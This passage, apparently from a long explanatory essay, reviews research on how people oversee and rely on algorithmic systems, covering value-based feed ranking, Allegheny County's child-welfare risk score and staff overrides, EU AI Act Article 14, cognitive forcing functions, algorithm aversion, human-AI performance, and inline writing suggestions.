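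People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger (by about five points out of 100) and less sadness (by about four) while scrolling. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. The experiment found no significant change in how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted posts.

Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. They had agreed to take part, but the researchers chose the value, the eight attitudes and the direction of the change. The study therefore provides strong evidence that ranking affects people, but little evidence about whether they can control it.

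### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) was a larger follow-up that tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, with 9,386 people. Three of the algorithms had won a competition judged by other researchers. One of these added posts from credible and politically varied news sources. Another algorithm, which the research team chose itself, promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage.

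Together, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. The team's preselected index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. The team found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. However, the extension worked only on computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so a platform that changed everyone's feed might well see a larger effect.

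Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. So platforms can't assume that every change to their current ranking will reduce the time users spend on them.

People's ratings of their experience fell slightly on average, mainly because of two of the algorithms. One of these, which added news, had one of the largest effects in reducing polarization (0.044 standard deviations) but also lowered ratings the most (0.068). Another algorithm, which promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage, reduced polarization almost as much (0.042) without significantly lowering ratings. Stray and colleagues don't know why adding news lowered ratings. They suggest that negative news can be upsetting, or that the extra posts pushed out others that people valued.

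### Who should pick the values?

Leaving a feed's ranking unchanged still favours some values over others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured the values in participants' existing X feeds and found that pleasure and novelty were the strongest, and that values centred on oneself were much stronger than those centred on society. A platform might reply that it picks no values and simply shows people what they choose, but this defence works only if clicks are a good measure of what people want.

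The obvious alternative is to let each user decide, since one rule can't suit everyone and people may have good reasons for unusual choices. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention that some users want to see misinformation so they can discuss it with relatives who believe it, while others want it removed. Unlike the food charity, a platform can give each user a different result.

Critics of user choice worry that people will filter out every value they dislike and hear only from their own side. Kolluri and colleagues take this risk seriously because people's values are related to their politics. One remedy would let users raise or lower a value only within the range common among other users, so nobody could filter it out completely. This seems reasonable, although someone would still have to set the range.

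Users' choices also depend on which values they are offered. In Kolluri and colleagues' experiment, people gave "Equality" an average weight of 0.50 when choosing from a shorter list but 0.07 when choosing from the full library, perhaps because they preferred more specific options such as tolerance and compassion. Both groups chose freely, but a company looking at their sliders would draw different conclusions about how much users care about equality. Kolluri and colleagues leave open whether a committee should decide what goes into the library or anyone should be able to add to it.

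Hsu and colleagues' sliders were little used, which suggests that many people won't choose at all. Whoever sets the default then decides for them, as with LookOut.

Researchers can test a default before anyone adopts it, and they don't profit from the time people spend scrolling. But nobody elected them to decide how warmly Americans should feel about each other. Researchers in both experiments have answers to this objection. Piccardi and colleagues found no detectable difference in the effect between the parties, and their colleague Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship led the team to move posts rather than remove any. Stray and colleagues say they want to make political conflict more constructive rather than eliminate it. These are good reasons to run an experiment with people who have agreed to it, but they don't settle whether a platform should apply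 the result to a billion people without their consent, especially when some versions made the experience slightly worse.

Only the platforms can change the ranking for everyone, on phones as well as computers, and choose from every available post. They also have the strongest motive to put engagement ahead of users' values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues expect that companies would combine values with engagement, and note that engagement often dominates decisions about what to launch. They acknowledge that a platform or a government could use the same method to force its own values on people.

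The best way to set a value in the ranking probably depends on whom it affects. How much humour or news a person sees mainly affects that person, so they should be able to choose it. Hostility also affects others, because people pass it on. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that less polarized users share less polarizing content. This justifies a shared default that ranks hostile posts lower, as long as the platform publishes the weights and lets users change them. Outside researchers could then check whether the sliders work, as Mozilla did with YouTube's buttons.

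## Child-welfare screening: staff who can override the score

Unlike a social media user, who can adjust a feed or close the app, a family suspected of mistreating a child has no such control over the software that helps officials decide whether to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the family depends on county staff, who can override the software's recommendation. Several research teams have studied when staff do this, and the county gave them unusual access to its data and offices.

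### What the score predicts

When a teacher or relative calls Allegheny County's hotline about a child, a call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family in public records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. The records contain hundreds of pieces of information, too many for anyone to use systematically on every call. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has condensed them into a single score. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the tool as still in use, and as a support for professional judgement rather than a replacement.

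The score runs from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest). Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) describes a display shaped like a thermometer. According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), the first version predicted both whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Staff saw only the highest score from either prediction for any child in the family, so a family with more children had more chances of a high score.

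If any child scored 18 or more for foster care, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. Despite the name, a supervisor can still decide against investigating, but must use an override procedure to do so, as Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Suppose a boy scores 19 for a repeat report and 16 for foster care. The staff see 19 and can close the case in the usual way. If his sister scores 18 for foster care, the staff still see 19, but closing the case now requires an override.

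This friction works only in favour of investigating, with good reason, since a missed case can cost a child's life. But the tool's own documentation, which Cheng and colleagues quote, acknowledges that an investigation can harm a family as well as lead to help.

Allegheny County has described the "risk" behind the score in two different ways. Its web page says that the score estimates the likelihood of harm within two years. A description by Allegheny County (2019), published after a second version replaced the first in December 2018, says that the tool predicts a later foster care placement. A child can suffer harm that nobody discovers, and a placement depends partly on what officials decide. A program trained on past placements therefore reflects those decisions as well as danger to children.

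### When the displayed score was wrong

During the tool's first 17 months, staff sometimes saw the wrong score because a fault made some database queries return zeros. A family with a history of child-welfare cases could look like one without. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated later from corrected data. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but the errors allowed a test that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. They changed a family's score without changing its circumstances, so the researchers could see which of the two staff followed.

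The analysis covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. It excluded reports that the law required staff to investigate and reports about families with an open case, because staff had no choice to make.

The tool changed which families the county investigated more than how many. Before the county introduced it, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have counted as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it had the resources for.

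| What staff saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Any case labelled mandatory | 66% |
| A case labelled mandatory only because of an error | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Staff were good at noticing danger that the score did not reflect. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label about equally often, however low the displayed score was. Their suspicions were often justified. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

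Staff were less good at correcting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no clear sign that they did so, except at the top of the scale. Staff investigated 57% of the cases where only an error had made investigation mandatory, which is above the rate for all reports. Many of these families may also have had fairly high correct scores, so we can't tell how many needless investigations the error caused. The comparison also treats the recalculated score as the right answer, but that score is only what the program should have displayed, not proof of what was happening in the child's home.

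De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well because they had heard the call, could open the original records, had time to read them, and had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. The study couldn't separate these influences. As those staff leave, fewer workers will have experience of deciding without a score. At a child-abuse hotline studied in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, newer workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without it. That isn't necessarily overreliance, because the score is usually informative. But an agency whose new staff have never worked without a score may have fewer people who can tell when it is wrong.

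The tool showed no explanation with its score. A list of the inputs might have shown staff the zeros, but it might also have looked complete enough that they stopped opening the original records, which had the correct information.

### Racial disparity with and without the staff

Cheng and colleagues asked whether letting the same tool's score decide, by investigating every child in the high-risk range of 15 to 20, would have made the gap between Black and white children larger or smaller than it was under the staff's decisions.

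Their paper reported a gap of 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 for staff using it. In April 2022 the county told them their data contained errors and sent a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all their analyses on it in an *Extended Analysis*, which gives these figures.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
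| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more children of both races, which can widen the gap between them in percentage points. But the ratio would also have been larger, with Black children 1.36 times as likely as white children to be investigated, compared with 1.16 times when staff made the decisions.

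The first row of the table shows that the staff's gap was almost the same before they had the tool. The study therefore shows that staff kept most of the tool's disparity out of their decisions, not that people and software together were much fairer than people alone. A smaller gap also isn't automatically fairer because, as Cheng and colleagues note, a real difference in children's need or risk could justify some of it.

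The original paper also found that the tool alone was more accurate than the staff, by 51.0% to 46.5%. The corrected data reversed this, with staff ahead by 50.4% to 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because it scores staff on predicting repeat reports and foster care, which the staff were not trying to do.

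In a blog post about the study, GroupLens (2022), a research lab at the University of Minnesota, gives an example of what the staff were doing. A worker checked a family's criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents were abusing drugs. A prison term from ten years earlier, the worker said, "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The tool's first version used criminal history as an input and could not exclude this record as irrelevant to the call.

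In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparity in investigations of children with low scores. One explanation it offers is that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Workers and scores can therefore correct each other's biases, provided workers treat the score as evidence and not as an instruction.

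### What an override requires

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the county's office, observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, and seven of those calls led to a recommendation made with the tool. The tool had been in use for half a decade, but many staff still found it a source of tension and thought its designers had missed a chance to complement their abilities.

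The staff relied on the score less when they knew something about a family that wasn't in the model's data. The score comes from administrative records, so it doesn't reflect what the caller has just said. A screener has reason to disagree with a high score after hearing that a grandmother has moved in to look after the children, or with a low score after hearing a frightened child in the background. Without such information, a screener can only guess when to override, even after looking at the score again.

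Using that information takes time. Kawakami and colleagues saw two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, about six and a half minutes each, from reports screeners had already prepared. Other agencies have less time for this. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), 16 of 20 participants at another child-welfare agency said they couldn't use its algorithms as intended, for reasons such as high caseloads. One assessment required them to interview foster parents, relatives and teachers to get consistent information.

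Staff also need to be able to disagree with the score without suffering for it. Kawakami and colleagues found that pressures and incentives within the organisation affected how far people relied on it. This is easy to understand when the score is 18 or above, because a supervisor who investigates and finds nothing has followed the policy, but if they close the case and the child is later hurt, there is a record that they overrode a warning.

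Some overrides are mistakes, so removing every check on them would be a poor solution. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied on automation less blindly when they had to account for their decisions. An agency could instead ask supervisors to give reasons both when they override the score and when they investigate against their own judgement. This would take time that staff also need for reading the records.

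It may also matter whether screeners form a view before they see the score. Cheng and colleagues describe screeners as making a recommendation before running the tool, whereas Kawakami and colleagues describe them as using the score to make it. People who have already formed a view can notice when the score differs from it, which is why designers have tested having people decide first as a remedy for overreliance.

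### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act doesn't govern Allegheny County's tool in the United States, and the requirement doesn't apply in Europe yet either. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as decisions about public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety laws.

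The county's experience still helps to show what the article would mean in practice.

| What Article 14 wants the overseer to be able to do | Allegheny County's tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Staff made up for many wrong scores, apparently without discovering the fault |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Staff didn't follow the score blindly, but they corrected high scores less well than low ones |
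| Interpret the output correctly | A high score means that a repeat report or foster care is likely, and not that the current allegation is true |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Supervisors can, with an extra procedure at 18 or above |
| Stop the system safely | A stop button would add little, because nothing happens until a person decides |

Detecting malfunctions is the hardest of these for a screener. A screener may notice that one family's score looks too low, but someone has to look at many cases together to discover that a database is returning zeros for hundreds of families. Overrides could help if the agency collected them, since repeated disagreement about similar families would suggest a fault in the tool.

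Article 14 is also mainly about design. Elsewhere, the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It doesn't specify how much time each decision should get, and it contains no specific protection for workers whose managers think they override too often. An agency could buy a system that satisfies Article 14 and then give its staff too many cases to use it properly.

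### Can an oversight rule do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that rules like this can make things worse. He says most research finds that people can't reliably oversee algorithms, so they don't provide the protection against errors, bias and inflexibility that policymakers expect. A rule that assumes they do creates a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed tool because a human will check it, and when the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the human.

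Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence. This would move the burden from the call screener to the agency.

Allegheny County is a counterexample to the claim that people can't oversee a scoring model. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude from the case that designers should strengthen people's ability to catch errors, because every statistical model makes mistakes and technical faults are always possible. If the county had automated the decision because it doubted its staff, the wrong scores would have directly determined what happened in those cases.

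But results from one office with experienced staff can't refute a claim about most of the evidence. In a study of bail decisions in Kentucky that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap. The judges had as much formal power to disagree as the county's supervisors, but their overrides did harm. So a law that only requires a right to override can't guarantee better decisions.

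A defender of Article 14 could reply that it also puts duties on the developer, who has to make the system understandable and its output possible to reject, so the overseer doesn't bear all the responsibility. This answers part of Green's complaint about accountability, but not his complaint about evidence, because a well-designed override can still fail in a particular office.

Green's demand for evidence seems right, and the studies in Allegheny County suggest that agencies could meet it. The county kept the displayed scores, the decisions and the later outcomes, and let outsiders compare them. Another agency could use the same kinds of records to check whether its staff catch errors or add their own. Such tests need repeating, though, because tools change. The figures on wrong scores and racial disparity come from the tool's first version, which the county replaced in 2018. Stapleton and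 colleagues' corrections also show how much a result can depend on which cases the analysts include.

### Whose agency the advisers want to protect

On 16 November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and one on ethics, published a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, on the Ethics Advice Mechanism's website. They argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. In their view, lower-risk uses of AI can move faster, but high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them, and they call for incident reporting and learning from near misses. The groups say regulation should always safeguard human agency, among other things.

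Some of what the advisers want is close to Green's institutional oversight. Independent evaluation and incident reports could reveal a fault like the county's, which a single overseer would probably miss. The advisers also want the AI Act enforced effectively and existing legislation not weakened. They made these requests less than four months after an amendment took effect that delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

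The statement's abstract doesn't specify whose agency it means. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from DG Humana, an educational non-profit, raises this question with an imaginary housing clerk. Each morning she gets a ranked list of 200 applicants, with a one-line reason for each, and has 40 minutes to check it, or 12 seconds per person. She may move anyone up or down, but she can't see what the ranking left out. Formally, she has the same power as Allegheny County's supervisors, but she lacks the time and information that made theirs useful.

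Even if she had both, the applicants would still have no say. DG Humana points out that protecting the overseer's agency may not protect that of the person whose life the decision affects. The county's hotline has the same problem, because the screener usually talks to the person reporting the family, not to the family. A parent who could see the records behind the score might point out that one is out of date or belongs to someone else. Showing parents these records before an urgent decision would be hard, and sometimes dangerous for the child, but an agency could do it once an investigation had begun.

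## Decision aids that make people think before accepting advice

The call screeners in Allegheny County could compare a score with what the caller had told them. Other people who take advice from software often have less to compare it with and may accept it even when it is wrong. Designers first tried having the software explain its advice. When explanations helped less than they had hoped, some tried making the advice harder to get.

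### Why an explanation may not help

Suppose an assistant recommends a phone contract and says it is the cheapest for somebody who uses 20 gigabytes a month. This explanation helps a customer who looks up their own usage and finds that it is only five gigabytes, because they can see that the contract may not suit them. But looking it up takes effort, and a customer in a hurry may assume the assistant is competent because its explanation sounds sensible.

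In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people usually don't think carefully about each piece of AI advice. They draw on dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions by rules of thumb and reason carefully only occasionally, because careful reasoning is slow and tiring. They argue that people therefore form a general opinion of how good an AI is, and that an explanation can improve that opinion even if the explanation is wrong.

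Explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. An assistant that highlights the relevant sentence in a contract would therefore probably reduce overreliance, but one that lists forty factors behind a forecast probably wouldn't.

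### The meal experiment

Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt a quick decision to make the person think about it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" prompt doctors to reconsider. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions for AI advice.

Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. The researchers simulated the AI and had it miss the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals, so that it recommended replacing something harmless. They compared six designs:

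- No AI.
- The AI's suggestions with an explanation, which gave the estimated cut in carbohydrate and the similarity in flavour.
- The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure.
- The suggestions and explanation hidden behind a button (forcing).
- The suggestions and explanation shown only after the person had answered, with a chance to change the answer (forcing).
- The suggestions and explanation shown after a 30-second wait (forcing).

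Each participant worked through two sets of meals, each with a different design. The table puts the designs into two groups: the two that showed explanations immediately and the three that used forcing.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

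Forcing people to think before accepting advice reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, and the three designs that did this didn't differ significantly from one another. But people without any AI did much better on the same meals, so forcing undid less than half of the damage that the bad advice caused.

Forcing also did not improve results across all meals, and the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time, did better than every group. One reason may be that people who stopped to think rejected some good advice along with the bad. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people who saw explanations at once chose correctly about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% for people in the forcing designs. That gap is small and could be due to chance.

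People also tended to handle wrong advice best with the designs they trusted and liked least. Buçinca and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how well a design works and whether people will accept it. But the average differences were modest. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), and the differences in trust and preference were not significant.

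To see who benefited, the team split participants in half by their "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% among those who enjoyed it more. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. When the AI was wrong, both groups got better at spotting the right ingredient to remove, but only those higher in need for cognition got significantly better at the whole task, including choosing the replacement. They also liked and trusted the forcing designs less. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such designs could widen the gap between people who already do well and people who don't.

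Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who got less enjoyment from thinking. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites findings that forcing can make automation bias worse.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on the plans that an AI shows before a piece of writing. The 214 participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, about what would happen if a step changed, about both, or about neither. When the AI's work contained planted errors, the assumptions group accepted it least often and the "what if" group most often, but neither group's acceptance rate differed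 significantly from that of people who got no questions. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had the lowest accuracy of all the groups. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so user preference would have been a poor basis for choosing a design.

### Does a small adjustment protect agency?

Other researchers have worried that people rely on software too little. People often avoid a forecasting formula once they have seen it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust it, even slightly.

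In one experiment, 288 people estimated how 20 real school students had ranked, on a scale of 100, in a maths test, and earned more for better estimates. They could use a statistical model that was wrong by 17.5 points on average. Only 32% chose it when they couldn't change its forecasts, but 76% did when they could adjust each one by up to ten points.

A later experiment with 816 people varied the limit.

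| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

People hardly cared how much control they had, as long as they had some. A two-point change can't do much to correct a forecast that is wrong by 17.5 points, so this control mostly made people more willing to accept the forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge this, since their aim was to get people to use better forecasts.

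The small control wasn't a trick, because participants knew its limit, unlike the people whose feed settings secretly shuffled posts at random. They could also choose whether to use the model at all, which was more important, and those who were allowed to adjust it made smaller errors on average. But the same small control could just as easily lead people to accept a bad algorithm. If an assistant books your meeting for eight o'clock and lets you move it by up to ten minutes, you may feel better about the booking and still miss the walk to school.

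Letting people adjust a model's output protects their agency only if they can change it enough to fix the mistakes they care about, as when a child-welfare supervisor reverses a recommendation. Allowing such large changes can reduce accuracy. In another of the experiments, people who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount did no better than people who couldn't change any. A tight limit is therefore reasonable when people only want an accurate forecast, but it's a poor choice when the person has important information that the model lacks.

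### When people and AI do better together

The AI in the meal experiment did better alone than with people, which is a common result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024; not the Vaccaro who tested feed settings), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured each effect as the difference between two average scores, divided by the typical variation in individual scores.

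People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 of this unit, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

The pattern appears in one of the experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Explanations made no significant difference to the results.

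Human-AI combinations did worse when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) and better when people created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, though this gain could be due to chance).

As models improve, AI alone should more often outperform people, so a person's involvement should more often reduce accuracy. The newest evidence fits this but doesn't prove it. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on 171 results, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 estimate. The agents may also have misread some papers, as the human checks were small. Because experiments take time to publish, some from 2026 still used GPT-4o, a 2024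 model, so the average may understate how often AI now does better alone.

Asking people to approve every answer may therefore be the wrong way to involve them. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. When scheduling a meeting, for example, you could say which hours are off limits and let the assistant compare the calendars. You would then handle the part that depends on your values, which the accuracy scores in these experiments don't measure.

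### Time pressure, learning and critical thinking

Asking people to think first assumes they have time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people conflicting documents about pollution in a town and asked them to write an essay defending a decision. People had either 10 or 30 minutes, and a chatbot was available at different points. The scores mainly reflect how many valid arguments people made.

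| When people could use the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given ten minutes did best if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given thirty did better on average if they began alone. The overall reversal was statistically significant, but the differences between individual groups at thirty minutes were not. People who had the chatbot throughout the thirty minutes remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Those who got it late made about as many arguments as people without it, and their essays were less one-sided. So it seems better to work alone first when there is half an hour, but to use the chatbot from the start when time is short.

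Help can also affect what people do after it ends. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the assistant solved 57%, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. The experiment may have screened out more weak solvers from the group that worked alone. A larger experiment that avoided this flaw found a smaller gap, 71% compared with 77%.

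In the larger experiment, most participants with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the last problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so asking for hints may not have caused the difference, but the two groups had started out at similar levels.

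The pattern appears in schools too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised students' scores in maths practice by 48%, but in an exam without it they scored 17% lower than other students. A version designed as a tutor reduced this harm.

None of this proves that people lose skills permanently. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes this point about the fraction experiments and a trial in which programmers using AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. It also cites a study that found no later loss of skill, and warns that people's reports of thinking less hard with AI describe an experience, not a measured decline.

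*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles used AI more when each request cost less, and that those who used it did worse after it was removed. How much they still reasoned for themselves mattered more than how often they asked. This suggests that adding friction by raising the price of requests would reduce their number, but might not help much unless people spent the time reasoning.

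Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared six kinds of friction with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One chatbot required at least 20 words before it would reply, one made people draft their own answer first, one replied only with questions, and another blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at once. All six took more time and effort than an ordinary chatbot and made people feel that the text was more their own, but only some helped them remember it. Holding down keys made copying impractical, so people had to find their own words, even though the action itself required no thought about the subject. Friction got in the way when people focused on satisfying the rule instead of doing the task.

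### What 1,223 papers emphasise

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, argue that HCI researchers have neglected this. They used a program to classify 1,223 papers on AI from 2023 to early March 2026. Of the 2026 papers, 67.3% were about removing effort for users, 19.6% about making AI agents more capable and independent, and 13.1% about protecting people's judgement, down from 19.1% in 2025.

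A classification like this can show roughly what a field writes about, but not whether the larger group of papers does harm. A tool that spares people tedious work may leave them more time to think. The program also had to put each paper under one heading, although a design can both reduce effort and protect judgement. Xu and colleagues kept only papers that the program classified with high confidence, and these may not be typical of the rest.

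The decline in 2026 is the weakest part of the finding because it is based on about ten weeks of papers, all from before that year's CHI conference in April, where Zhi and colleagues presented their experiment. A share can also fall while the number of papers grows. The large majority in favor of removing effort is more believable, and unsurprising in a field that has long tried to make computers easier to use.

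### When added seconds repay themselves

Making people think before they accept advice can help them catch errors they would miss with only an explanation, and keep them practising skills they don't want to lose. But it slows every decision, including the many where the advice was fine, and people avoid it if they can. Buçinca and colleagues expect fewer people to use designs that force them to think first.

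Here is a made-up example. An office worker checks 100 AI-written replies to customers a day, and a designer adds a ten-second pause before each can go out. That costs 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Suppose that because of the pause the worker catches an extra 20% of the wrong replies but also spoils 2% of the good ones by "correcting" them. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the pause saves time when:

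(0.20 × wrong replies − 0.02 × good replies) × seconds lost per mistake > 1,000

| Wrong replies per 100 | Extra errors caught | Good replies spoiled | Mistakes avoided | The pause pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 83 minutes |
| 5 | 1 | 1.9 | −0.9 | Never |

As the AI improves, the same pause goes from useful to harmful. In the last row, the pause causes more mistakes than it prevents, so it would still be harmful if each mistake were more serious.

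A better design would pause only where errors are likely, as Buçinca and colleagues propose. In the second row's example, if the ten replies the AI is least sure of include five of the ten wrong ones, pausing only on those ten uncertain replies would take 100 seconds and, on average, catch one error and spoil 0.1 good replies. That is worthwhile if avoiding a mistake is worth more than about two minutes. But the design depends on the AI being unsure when it's wrong, because its confident errors would go out without a pause.

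The calculation counts thinking as a drawback, which is wrong for people who want to learn fractions or who, like the Christians in the prayer study, value the effort itself. They could choose friction in advance, as people do when they block distracting apps for an evening, but some who might benefit wouldn't choose it. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers, describes one who copied the AI's text word for word and rejected friction outright.

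The paper criticizes earlier researchers for studying whether to add friction but not who bears the burden. If the employer adds the pause and still expects 100 replies a day, the office worker, who didn't choose it, has to make up the 17 minutes, probably by reading the replies less carefully.

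## Writing assistants: who decides what the text says

Unlike office workers who check finished AI-written replies, people who write with an AI assistant make decisions about its words every few seconds, often mid-sentence. The result goes out under their own name.

Many email programs and word processors offer inline suggestions, the grey text that appears after the cursor. When the writer pauses, the program sends what they have typed to a language model, which predicts a likely continuation. Pressing Tab adds the grey words to the text, and typing anything else clears them. In versions researchers built for experiments, a suggestion appeared about half a second to two seconds after the writer stopped typing.

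Suppose you are turning down an evening meeting. You type "I'm afraid I can't come on Thursday because" and stop to think about how much to tell your colleague about your daughter's school play. The program offers "I have a prior commitment", which is true, polite and takes one key to accept. By accepting it, you choose those words, perhaps without ever deciding to leave out the play.

People often pause to work out what to say, so a suggestion can appear before they have formed their own idea. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a post with an inline assistant, replaying each session on screen to help them remember it. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions. Reading and judging suggestions had become a central part of writing and left less room for coming up with ideas. Writers often elaborated on suggestions that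 appeared before they had finished thinking. Topics raised in suggestions were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the team accounted for text that people had accepted directly.

The writers didn't notice this influence. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text, but people are unlikely to edit out an influence they haven't noticed.

### An assistant with an opinion

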